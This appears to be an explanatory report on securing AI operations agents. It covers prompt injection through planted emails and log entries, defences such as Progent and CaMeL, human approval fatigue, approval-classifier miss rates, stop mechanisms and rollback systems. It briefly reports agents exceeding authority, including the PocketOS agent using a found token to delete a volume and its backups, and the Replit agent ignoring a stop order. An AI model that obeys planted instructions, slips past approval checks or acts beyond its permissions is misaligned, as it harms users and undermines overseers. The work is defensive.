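The paper contains no measurements, so it is unknown how often attacks succeed and how much the protections reduce the agent's speed and useful work. It proposes experiments to measure this, such as adding one layer of protection at a time and repeating the same attacks. According to the paper, there is also no common format for the request that a gateway sends to a policy engine. A company that changes its gateway may therefore have to adapt its rules as well.

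### How well the checks stop attacks

Researchers have measured some other systems that check tool calls outside the model. One of them, Progent, gives the agent a set of rules for each task and adjusts the rules as the task develops. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent whose user wants it to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

1. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request. They allow only a search for Alice's email.
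2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules that also allow reading emails, looking up the account and posting to Slack. This gives the agent more access, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes limiting messages to that name. This only reduces access, so it takes effect at once.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The agent tries to do so, but no rule allows it to send email, and Progent blocks the request.

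The attacker's text might also fool the model that writes the rules into proposing permission to send email. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that settles questions of logic, to check whether the new rules allow anything the old ones didn't. If they do, the change needs approval. Changes that only narrow the agent's permissions take effect automatically.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB (Agent Security Bench). AgentDojo pairs ordinary tasks with planted instructions. An attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted.

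| Benchmark | Successful attacks without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

They report that the agents remained as useful as before, and that only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval. These are large improvements, but a few attacks can still work reliably even when the average success rate is low, and an attacker needs only one of them.

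The protection also depends on who approves the extra access. Progent can send requests for it to a person, refuse them all, or accept them all, but accepting them all would let an attacker's request through. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent covers only tool calls, so it doesn't stop attacks that change what the agent writes to its user. At the shop, such an attack could put a false diagnosis in the agent's report to the engineer.

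CaMeL, also from 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the language model that decides what to do. That model writes a complete plan from the user's request before any untrusted text arrives. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and can only extract information such as a date or an address. An interpreter program then carries out the plan. It tracks where each piece of information came from and checks this against the rules before every tool call. If an attacker's email supplies a new recipient for a confidential file, the interpreter can refuse to send the file because the address came from an untrusted source.

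*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, and that agents using it performed tasks about as well as unprotected ones. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that an ordinary sandbox that permits outgoing email can't stop an agent from putting private data into a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can check where the data came from. But CaMeL's plans use a form of Python with some features that make it hard to prove where information may flow. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security.

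CaMeL suits tasks whose steps are clear from the request. The to-do list in Alice's email would be difficult for it, because the user wants the agent to follow instructions it hasn't read yet. Outages cause a similar problem, because the planning model could write "if the errors began after the release, roll back" without seeing the logs, but would need to foresee every likely cause. A false log entry could still trigger the rollback by giving the second model the wrong time for the first error. The attacker couldn't add steps to the plan, but could influence which planned steps the agent takes.

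Podala Narasimha's more recent adaptation of CaMeL for operations work uses a separate reader and planner, but nobody has published tests of it. Defences generally do worse against attackers who understand and adapt to them.

AgentDojo's tasks involve activities such as email and payments, so its results don't show how these systems would perform during an outage. Podala Narasimha proposes a similar benchmark for Kubernetes, with planted text in logs, tickets and tool descriptions. That benchmark should also count how often the agent has to wait for approval, because the 6% from AgentDojo may be misleading for outages. If Progent protected the shop's agent, the first set of rules might allow only reading logs. The agent would then need approval for more access to roll back the release, and that rollback would be both the only change needing approval and the fix for the checkout.

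## When should an agent stop and ask a person?

At 3:06 a.m. the shop's agent is ready to roll back the checkout, and the engineer who could approve this is asleep. Waking the engineer keeps the checkout down for several more minutes, but if the agent acts alone, nobody checks its diagnosis before it changes a live system. The shop has to decide in advance which actions justify waiting for approval. That depends on the action and on how likely a person is to notice a problem with it.

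### Grounds for asking

Most proposals for when an agent should stop and ask a person combine four criteria: how much harm an action could do, whether anyone can undo it, how uncertain the situation is, and whether the action departs from the task.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance advise operators to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They say a person should approve actions such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, since the logs are the evidence of what the agent did.

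Similarly, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for digital industries, recommends checkpoints for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour (such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work) and anything above a limit that the user has set. The framework counts sending a message as irreversible, so under it the shop's agent should ask before it writes to customers, and Azure SRE Agent's default for emails is too loose.

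Developers want agents to stop at much the same points. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Among developers who had to step in when agents changed more than they asked for, 59% wanted a check-in when the agent departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the others.

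An action outside the task is easy to overlook because it may look harmless by itself. A rule requiring the PocketOS agent to ask before using any credential from outside its task would have stopped it before the deletion, whatever it had inferred about the token it found.

The Five Eyes agencies want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when an agent needs approval. An agent that has misread an outage may also misjudge whether its repair is risky. But the agencies also want agents to stop and escalate when they are uncertain, which seems to give the decision back to the agent. Language models don't reliably recognise their own uncertainty. The agencies note that training typically rewards answers that people rate highly, not the ability to recognise a question the model can't answer.

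The two recommendations are compatible if the operator defines what counts as uncertainty and the gateway detects it. The shop could require the agent to ask a person whenever the first repair has failed, or whenever the agent's description of the release doesn't match the deployment system's record. The agent could still ask more often than the rules require, but not less often.

The agencies accept agreement among several agents when the stakes are moderate, but also want a person's approval when they are high. A second agent can catch a slip such as a wrong version number, but it is much less useful against false evidence that both agents read. In the log experiment by Pasquini and colleagues, the attack succeeded 96% of the time against one model and 84% against the other. Even if the models made their mistakes independently, both would accept the false diagnosis about 81% of the time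 (0.96 × 0.84). The second agent should therefore get its evidence from a different source, such as the payment company's own status page.

### The price of a question

A simple calculation shows when asking is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *q* the chance that the reviewer notices, and *w* the cost of waiting for an answer. The shop should ask when

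*q × p × L > w*

The left side is the loss that a review can be expected to prevent. All the figures below are invented.

| | Roll back the checkout | Delete a storage volume |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the action is wrong (*p*) | 5% | 2% |
| Loss if it is wrong (*L*) | $20,000 | $5 million |
| Chance the reviewer notices (*q*) | 70% | 70% |
| Loss prevented by asking (*q × p × L*) | $700 | $70,000 |
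| Ten minutes of outage (*w*) | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Better choice | Act | Ask |

Whether the agent should ask before the rollback depends on the time of day and the diagnosis. At 3 p.m. the engineer might reply within a minute, and the wait would cost only $300, so asking would be worth it. The shop could reasonably require approval during office hours and waive it at night, even though nobody is watching then. But if the chance of a mistake is above about 21%, the agent should wake the engineer even at 3 a.m.

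The share of errors the reviewer catches matters just as much. If the engineer catches only 3% of errors, asking before the deletion prevents an expected loss of $3,000. The wait also costs $3,000, so the shop gains nothing by asking.

The formula leaves out reviewers who reject a correct repair. Suppose the engineer wrongly rejects one good rollback in ten, and each rejection adds half an hour of outage, or $9,000. The expected cost is 0.1 × 0.95 × $9,000 = $855. That is more than the $700 the review saves, so asking would lose money on average even if the engineer answered instantly. The formula also treats each question separately, although people may pay less attention to the fortieth question than to the first.

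### How often reviewers notice

Most of the published figures on approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August.

These rates don't prove that users have stopped reading. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which is stronger evidence, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

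Anthropic also tested reviewers directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who met the command early in a session and about 5% among those who met it after 50 or more prompts.

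The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than an engineer running a live shop. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start, so fatigue may explain only part of the drop. And Anthropic published the study to justify replacing the prompts. Still, the result is so far below the 70% in the shop's calculation that these problems would have to be very large to explain the gap.

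The expected loss from the deletion is $100,000 (2% of $5 million). At a catch rate of 5%, asking first would prevent $5,000 of that, which still justifies the $3,000 wait but leaves an expected loss of $95,000. The shop would be much better off if its agent couldn't delete volumes at all.

The claim that people miss about a third of risky commands comes from a timed browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that wipes a disk, but 35% of commands that read passwords or reached outside the project. They approved the most deceptive command 64.7% of the time. That command ran a script that had a harmless-sounding name but sent data to an outside server, and the game displayed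 the script's contents just above the request.

Players also blocked many safe commands. For example, 45% refused a routine command that deletes old build files. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

The game's author says that it isn't an academic study and that about 34% of the commands were threats. Players knew this and were looking for threats, while Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command without warning. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary work, so the game probably overstates how well reviewers catch them, although its time pressure has the opposite effect.

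Surveys suggest that people know they skim permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, about a third said they had become less careful over time, and fewer than half believed they read requests carefully. But 76.6% said they checked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when the request was unexpected.

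Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, and 43% among those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unreviewed approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

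### Letting a model approve

An automatic approval classifier is a language model that approves or blocks an agent's requests in place of a person. Claude Code's version, auto mode, allows reading and ordinary edits within the project without a check. Everything else goes to the classifier, which works in two stages. The first quickly approves or blocks the request, and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the request, the second reasons about it before deciding.

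The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action, and removes tool results because attackers can insert text into them. In one example, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. The classifier should block this request because the job could have belonged to someone else.

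Anthropic measured both kinds of error in its first version:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%.

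The ratio of missed dangerous actions to blocked harmless ones depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose ten of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The classifier would catch about eight, miss two, and block about 40 harmless actions. Most of its blocks would be mistakes, but a mistaken block does little harm if the agent can find another way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks a person.

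In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" wants a tidier code change but hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

More recent results are better. In the study with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a person had approved. People stopped only six that the classifier had allowed. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, which hardly justifies a thousand interruptions. Anthropic also describes a case from its own systems in which the classifier intervened when Claude tried to shut down processes in about two thousand pods (small groups of programs that run together on a cluster).

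The evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and people who choose auto mode may do different work from people who don't.

The tests closest to the shop's situation come from *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), which covers the permission checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Its 128 tasks include restarting services and cancelling jobs, each with a list of the targets the agent may touch. The checkers do better when given an explicit scope. This fits Anthropic's account of its misses, since a classifier given the exact scope has less to infer about what the user authorised.

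When an alert starts the shop's agent during an overnight outage, nobody has said what they want done. The shop would have to write the authorisation beforehand, for example that a payment alert permits one restart and one rollback of the checkout. A classifier that never reads the logs would be hard to fool with a false log entry, but it couldn't detect that the agent had been fooled by one.

### Making a request worth reading

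To reduce fatigue, coding tools ask less often by letting users approve a whole class of actions at once, but many users approve too much. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule to allow shell commands, and Anthropic found that many of these rules allowed practically anything.

Fewer questions don't necessarily lead to better answers either. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action. A second group had a model approve the safe ones, and a third wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds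 of action.

| | Approve every action | A model approves some | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The group with standing rules did worst because it mostly postponed its decisions. It chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when asked. Some of these approvals may have been sincere, since a traveller might well want the lounge pass. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the standing-rules group, so the groups weren't fully random. But a company that writes "ask" beside every difficult action may be making the same mistake. The shop's engineers should decide as many cases as they can in advance, when they have time to think.

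The remaining questions should be easy to judge. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. Its example is Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, which explains complicated commands and their side effects in plain language. For the riskiest actions, IMDA suggests that the reviewer write a justification before deciding. Salerno and colleagues also suggest showing whether an action is reversible and letting people specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach.

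If the shop's release had changed the database, its rules would send the rollback to the engineer. A good request might contain the following:

| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Roll back the checkout from version 42 to version 41 |
| Reason | Payment errors began four minutes after version 42 went live |
| Reason for doubt | The payment company has reported delays since 2:50 a.m. |
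| Main risk | Version 41 may not be able to read 212 new orders |
| How to undo it | Release version 42 again, which takes about five minutes |
| Valid until | 3:20 a.m., or until the live version changes |

The agent shouldn't write all of this itself. If a planted log entry has misled it, its explanation will be wrong too, and probably persuasive. The version numbers, the order count and the payment company's status can come directly from the systems that hold them.

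The approval should apply only to the exact arguments in the request. If the engineer approves version 41, the gateway should reject version 40 and ask again. Looser approvals are risky because a command can resemble a familiar one but do something else. In another example from Tencent, a developer approves a command that downloads documentation. A later command starts the same way but also writes an unexpected file, so CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

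Showing the approver the exact command isn't always enough, because the same command can have different effects on different days. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a build command that runs code from a malicious component. The code reads the user's login key, but the approval prompt shows only the ordinary build command. To prevent this, the approval would have to cover the contents of every file the command runs. That is practical for a rollback to a fixed release, but rarely for a build that uses hundreds of components.

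Approvals should also expire. The Five Eyes agencies warn that attackers can exploit a stale "allow". Even without an attacker, an agent can misuse an outdated approval. For example, if the engineer approves the rollback at 3:10 and a colleague releases version 43 at 3:15, the rollback no longer does what the engineer expected.

A company can check whether its reviewers are paying attention. IMDA advises tracking how often they reject or change an action and how quickly they respond, and looking for individuals whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. A low rejection rate could mean that reviewers are approving requests without checking them, or that the agent rarely proposes a bad action. A company could measure directly how often reviewers catch bad requests by occasionally sending fake ones, like the one in Anthropic's experiment. A small company would learn little from this,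 because an engineer who sees four requests a month would take years to review enough of them for a meaningful figure.

### When nobody answers

IMDA recommends that an agent's action be denied by default when its human supervisors can't be reached. Claude Code's auto mode goes further when it runs without a screen, ending the run after too many blocked actions because there is nobody to ask. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode had become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026, but runs without a person present still start in manual mode.

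Denying by default is sensible for most business processes, because delaying a refund until morning does little harm. In an outage, doing nothing can be the most expensive choice. At $300 a minute, a checkout that stays down from 3:06 until the engineer wakes at 7 a.m. costs about $70,000. The expected loss from an unreviewed rollback is $1,000 (a 5% chance of losing $20,000).

The shop should let the agent go ahead after ten minutes of silence only for actions it would accept without any review, and the agent might as well take those at once. For any other action, the question gives no protection on nights when the engineer sleeps through it, and an attacker could plant a false diagnosis at an hour when nobody is likely to answer.

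For everything else, silence should lead to another person and then to refusal. The shop's rules for the night could look like this:

| Action | Ask at night? | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the checkout | No | Not applicable |
| Roll back one version, database unchanged | No | Not applicable |
| Roll back one version, database changed | Yes | Call a second engineer after five minutes, then leave the release alone |
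| Message customers | Yes | Send nothing; show a notice on the website that a person wrote beforehand |
| Delete a storage volume | No; always refuse | Not applicable |

In the third row, if both engineers sleep through their calls, a rule meant to protect the shop costs it a night's sales. A second engineer on call, or a release process that keeps database changes reversible, would reduce this risk more than any change to the agent.

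### The dispute over human approval

Critics argue that approval has become a formality. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, takes the 93% approval rate as an admission that human review isn't working as a control. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) adds that human review is hard to scale because companies expect to run thousands of agents. The scalex.dev game's author would rather confine agents to sandboxes and restrict their permissions than rely on a person as the fallback.

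The newsletter's title also hints at a moral objection. A company can present an approval button as human oversight and then blame whoever pressed it. An engineer who gets a vague request at 3 a.m. is responsible for the decision but has little chance of making a good one.

Some of the critics' own evidence supports requiring approval. Anthropic, which has the strongest commercial reason to dismiss manual review, says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. It repeated that advice in August, when it made auto mode the default. In Yan's experiment, the people who approved every action blocked more unrequested actions than either of the other groups, though only slightly more than the group with a model.

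People also have information that the agent doesn't. The engineer may remember that version 41 failed during the last sale, or may have heard that afternoon that a colleague is halfway through a repair. A classifier can check whether a rollback is within the agent's authority, but it lacks this information too. Some laws also require human oversight of certain AI systems.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of requests. Nearly all the evidence of fatigue concerns developers who see dozens of shell commands in an afternoon, most of them harmless. Nobody has published a catch rate for engineers who get one well-described request a month about a production system they know. These engineers might do far better than 13.6%, because the request is unusual and they have to deal with the consequences, but they might also do badly because they have just woken up and want to get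 the checkout working again.

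## How are an agent's actions halted, undone and investigated?

Some wrong actions will get past every check, either because a tired engineer approved them or because the organization's rules let the agent act alone. The organization then has to stop the agent, reverse the change and find out what happened. How well it can do this depends on what it set up before the outage.

### Before the agent acts

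To undo a change, a company needs a saved copy of the earlier state. For software, this is easy if agents propose changes as edits to files, as in Podala Narasimha's design, and the company keeps every past version of those files (version control). An engineer can then restore the earlier file, and other software updates the live system to match. If an agent tries to delete a service, Podala Narasimha's sample policy blocks the deletion and returns a message instructing the agent to propose it as a file edit instead.

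This arrangement can undo an emergency repair during an outage. If the agent changes the live system directly, the software that compares that system with the files may restore the old setting within minutes. Emergency repairs therefore have to go through the files too, unless an engineer pauses that software first.

Data is harder to restore. A backup protects the order records only if the agent can't delete it, and at PocketOS one call removed both the volume and its backups. The shop should keep its backups in a separate account that neither the agent nor any key it might find can access, and should practise restoring them. Even then, it would lose any data added after the last backup. With hourly backups, a deletion at 3:40 a.m. could erase 40 minutes of orders.

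Rate limits restrict how many changes an agent can make in a given time. They protect against runaway repairs, in which an agent keeps restarting a service that remains unhealthy. A circuit breaker blocks the agent from making any changes after a set number of failures, until a person restores its access. Neither measure protects against a single destructive call.

The stop mechanism has to work whatever the model does. Lemkin told the Replit agent to stop, but his instruction only added text to the model's input. A gateway can instead refuse every request that carries the agent's identity. This is often faster than revoking the agent's token, because many services keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. The stop also has to cover subagents, scheduled jobs and scripts that the agent started, because these can keep running after the model has stopped.

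For the investigation, the gateway should write the log and send it to storage where the agent's credentials can't change or delete anything. Some log systems also chain their entries together:

*fingerprint of entry n = F(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)*

*F* computes a short code, or fingerprint, from the text. If someone edits entry 5, its fingerprint no longer matches the one that went into entry 6. A person who controls the whole log could recompute every later fingerprint, so the company should regularly store a copy of the latest one somewhere else.

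An unaltered log can still be incomplete. Podala Narasimha recommends a single trace that connects the original request, the model's calls, the tool calls, the changes in Kubernetes and any approval. The organization should also keep the text that the agent read, because without it an investigator can't tell whether the agent reasoned badly or read false evidence. That text may include customer data, so the log itself needs protection.

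### After a wrong rollback

Suppose the payment processor caused the failed payments and the release had nothing to do with them, but the agent rolls back version 42 anyway. The rollback also removes that version's fix for a bug that charged some customers twice.

| Time | Event | Preparation that helps |
|---|---|---|
| 3:06 | The agent replaces version 42 with version 41 | The deployment system keeps version 42 |
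| 3:09 | Payments still fail, so the agent restarts the checkout | The rules allow one restart per alert |
| 3:12 | After two failed repairs, the circuit breaker blocks further changes and calls the engineer | The breaker sits in the gateway |
| 3:20 | The engineer finds the rollback in the log and releases version 42 again | The log shows the agent's changes separately |
| 3:25 | Version 42 is live, but payments still fail | None; the shop has to wait for the payment company |
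| 9:00 | Staff refund customers whom version 41 charged twice | Payment records the agent can't edit |

Releasing version 42 again restores the software but doesn't reverse the double charges. A refund is a compensating action, which makes up for an effect without erasing it. Some customers will already have seen the charge, and a few may have gone overdrawn.

The engineer should work out the cause from the log, not from the agent's own explanation. The engineer might find that the agent compared the release time with the time of the first errors but never checked the payment company's status page. The shop could then require that check before any rollback.

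The agent's memory may need cleaning up too. Podala Narasimha warns that planted text can enter an agent's long-term memory and influence later sessions. An accidental error can persist in the same way. If the agent has wrongly recorded that version 42 breaks payments, it may roll that version back again the next night.

### What nobody can take back

Messages and disclosures can't be undone. If the agent leaks a password, the shop can change it and make the leaked copy useless, but it can't change a customer's home address.

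For these actions, the shop can limit the damage in advance. The messaging tool could hold each message for five minutes so an engineer can cancel it, or send the first 50 messages and wait before sending the rest. Unlike the delay, the batch limit reduces the number of people affected even if no one is watching.

### Why stopping can do harm

An emergency stop can leave a change half-finished, which can be worse than either the old state or the new one. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) describes agents that apply only part of a change or repeat an external action, leaving a service that looks healthy but behaves unsafely.

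At the shop, a rollback might replace forty copies of the checkout a few at a time. If the stop takes effect after twenty, half the customers get version 41 and half get version 42, and one version may not be able to read a basket that the other saved. If the agent is stopped during a refund, after sending the request but before getting a reply, nobody at the shop knows whether the customer has the money, and sending the request again may pay them twice. A unique number on each refund would let the payment company ignore the duplicate request.

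A stop mechanism therefore needs more than one setting. It could block new changes and let the current one finish, reverse the current one, or freeze everything immediately. A freeze is right for an agent that is deleting files, because every further step does more damage. Finishing or reversing would be better for the rollback.

An engineer can't work all this out during an outage. Saul (2026), who runs AWS's incident response team for customers, advises companies to write a decision tree beforehand that covers what they can isolate without breaking production and what would happen if they did nothing. Stopping the shop's agent causes fairly little disruption, because the engineer can take over. A company whose agents handle thousands of orders an hour would need a plan for the work that piles up.

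### Repairs that must leave things no worse

STRATUS, a research system for repairing cloud services, makes undoing part of every repair. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, divided the work among four agents. One detects failures, one diagnoses them, one makes repairs and one reverses repairs that go wrong. The first two can only read. Their rule, called transactional no-regression, is that a failed repair must leave the system no worse than before. It works like a database transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all:

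1. The repair agent records the current state.
2. It runs up to 20 commands, while no other agent may change anything.
3. It measures the severity of the failure again. If severity is the same or lower, the changes stay. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, the undo agent reverses them.

STRATUS measures severity as a weighted sum:

*severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines*

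The undo agent works through a list of the changes, starting with the latest, and restores each affected part to its recorded state. This needs no judgement from a model. STRATUS refuses commands that cannot be undone, or replaces them with ones that can. For example, when the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves it to a backup volume instead.

Chen and colleagues prove that severity between repairs never exceeds its starting level. Reading does not change the system, a repair that is kept leaves severity equal or lower, and a failed repair is undone, which restores the previous state. They assume that only one agent makes changes at a time and that every undo is exact. They acknowledge that exact undo is difficult when a change affects an application's own data or outside systems.

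The guarantee also doesn't cover severity during the repair. In one of their examples, the agent reduces a service to zero copies, patches it and starts three copies again. Severity rises from 15 to 22, then falls to 11. The proof uses only the 15 and the 11, but customers would also experience the 22. Podala Narasimha's sample policy would block this repair at the first step because it forbids zero copies. If someone stopped the agent after the first step, the service would stay offline until a person or the undo agent restored it.

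The rule's effect on the shop depends on what severity leaves out. With invented weights of 1, 3 and 5, the rollback could turn out in three ways:

| Result of the rollback | Alerts | Broken commitments | Unhealthy machines | Severity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rollback | 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 | |
| Payments work again | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Keep |
| Nothing improves | 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 | Keep |
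| The search service fails too | 6 | 2 | 0 | 12 | Undo |

The wrong rollback at 3:06 belongs in the third row. Severity hasn't risen, so version 41 stays, along with its double charges, which trigger no alert. A rollback that removed a security fix would pass for the same reason. The shop could instead keep a repair only if severity falls. That would reverse useless changes, but also the first half of a repair that needs two steps.

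### How STRATUS performed

Chen and colleagues report that STRATUS succeeded at repairs at least 1.5 times as often as the best earlier agents on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, when tested with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3. Both benchmarks have weaknesses. For example, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *SREGym* that repeatedly restarting services clears the alert in 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the fault.

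SREGym is a newer and harder benchmark, and some of its authors also built STRATUS. It has 90 problems on live test systems, including disk errors and failures with several causes. In half the tests, the researchers added unrelated disturbances, such as brief network delays, because real systems always have some. They ran each agent three times on every problem and checked whether the system had recovered.

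| Agent and model | All problems | With disturbances | 13 new kinds of failure | New kinds, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 59.0% | 30.8% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 12.8% | 23.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 74.4% | 76.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 41.0% | 28.2% |

STRATUS had the best repair rate on a quiet system, which Clark and colleagues attribute to its ability to undo and retry. But Claude Code, a general coding agent using the same model, did much better than STRATUS when there were disturbances. One possible reason is that disturbances create and clear alerts on their own, so STRATUS's severity score is a less reliable sign of whether a repair worked. The choice of model also made a big difference. The figures for new kinds of failure come from only 39 runs each, and stronger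 models have come out since.

Agents often repaired a system without understanding what was wrong. When STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 misdiagnosed failures on a quiet system, it still fixed 61.5% of them, after an average of 3.8 attempts, compared with 1.9 when the diagnosis was right. This is a good argument for making actions easy to undo, since engineers also often restore a service first and look for the cause later. Repairing without a correct diagnosis also means more changes to a live system, and a fault that nobody has understood may return.

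All the agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. In several cases they found evidence of the real fault and ignored it because it didn't fit that explanation. The shop's agent makes the same mistake when it blames the release and overlooks the payment company.

SREGym measures how often agents repair a system, how long they take and how much text they process. It doesn't report how often a failed repair leaves the system worse, the outcome STRATUS's rule is supposed to prevent.

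Evidence from production is scarcer. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud reliability, lists several other operations agents in real use. One, XiHe, assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in a year and cut the time to find a cause by 25.8%. For another, DualLane, the reported figure for agent-induced errors was 7.1% after more than a year. All these figures come from the companies that built the agents, and nobody has independently replicated them. The survey's evidence for STRATUS comes only from benchmarks.

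### Turning incidents into new rules

STRATUS recovers from a failed repair, but its rule doesn't stop the agent from trying the same bad repair in the next outage. AIR (Agent Incident Response) tries to do both. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, published in February, describe rules with three parts. For the shop, one might read:

```
trigger    the agent has used the rollback tool
check      payments still fail and the payment company reports a fault
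remedy     release the newer version again, then confirm that it is running
```

The trigger determines when to apply the rule, so AIR doesn't have to evaluate every rule after every step. The agent then inspects the system to decide whether the check describes what has happened. If it does, the agent carries out the remedy and abandons its original task. It also writes a new guardrail based on the incident, such as "block a rollback while the payment company reports a fault". From then on, AIR compares the agent's plans with this guardrail and blocks any matching action before it runs.

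Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 on three kinds of agent: one that writes and runs code, a simulated household robot and one that uses a web browser. They gave the agents 1,210 risky tasks and counted only those in which the agent actually did something harmful. People judged the results. The totals across all categories were:

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Guardrail prevented a repeat |
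|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of the 122 that were reversible | 535 (94%) |
| Household robot | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

The perfect repair rate for code covers only about a fifth of the incidents. The researchers treated the other 445, which included deleted files and private files the agent had posted online, as irreversible. AIR checks for an incident after the action, so it could only report the damage in these cases and try to prevent a repeat.

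The results also depend on good rules. The researchers wrote the rules by hand from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks, but a company can't know its future incidents so precisely. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, detection fell to 85% for code, 89% for the browser and 96% for the robot. Some of GPT-5's remedies were impossible, such as restoring a file that no longer existed.

AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe robot tasks and 35 safe browser tasks, though the browser agent completed only 8 of the 35. It made safe tasks take about 1.4 times as long. After a harmful action, AIR took an average of 7 to 12 seconds to recognise the incident, 11 to 26 seconds to respond and 36 to 94 seconds to write the new guardrail. These delays matter little for a rollback, but they are too long to stop something like the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

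AIR's main weakness is that the agent judges its own actions. If the agent wrongly believes, because of a false log entry, that the release caused the outage, it may also conclude that the rollback was correct. Xiao and colleagues suggest sending decisions to a person when the agent has low confidence, but a misled agent may be very confident. STRATUS has an advantage here because it counts alerts, which don't depend on the agent's explanation.

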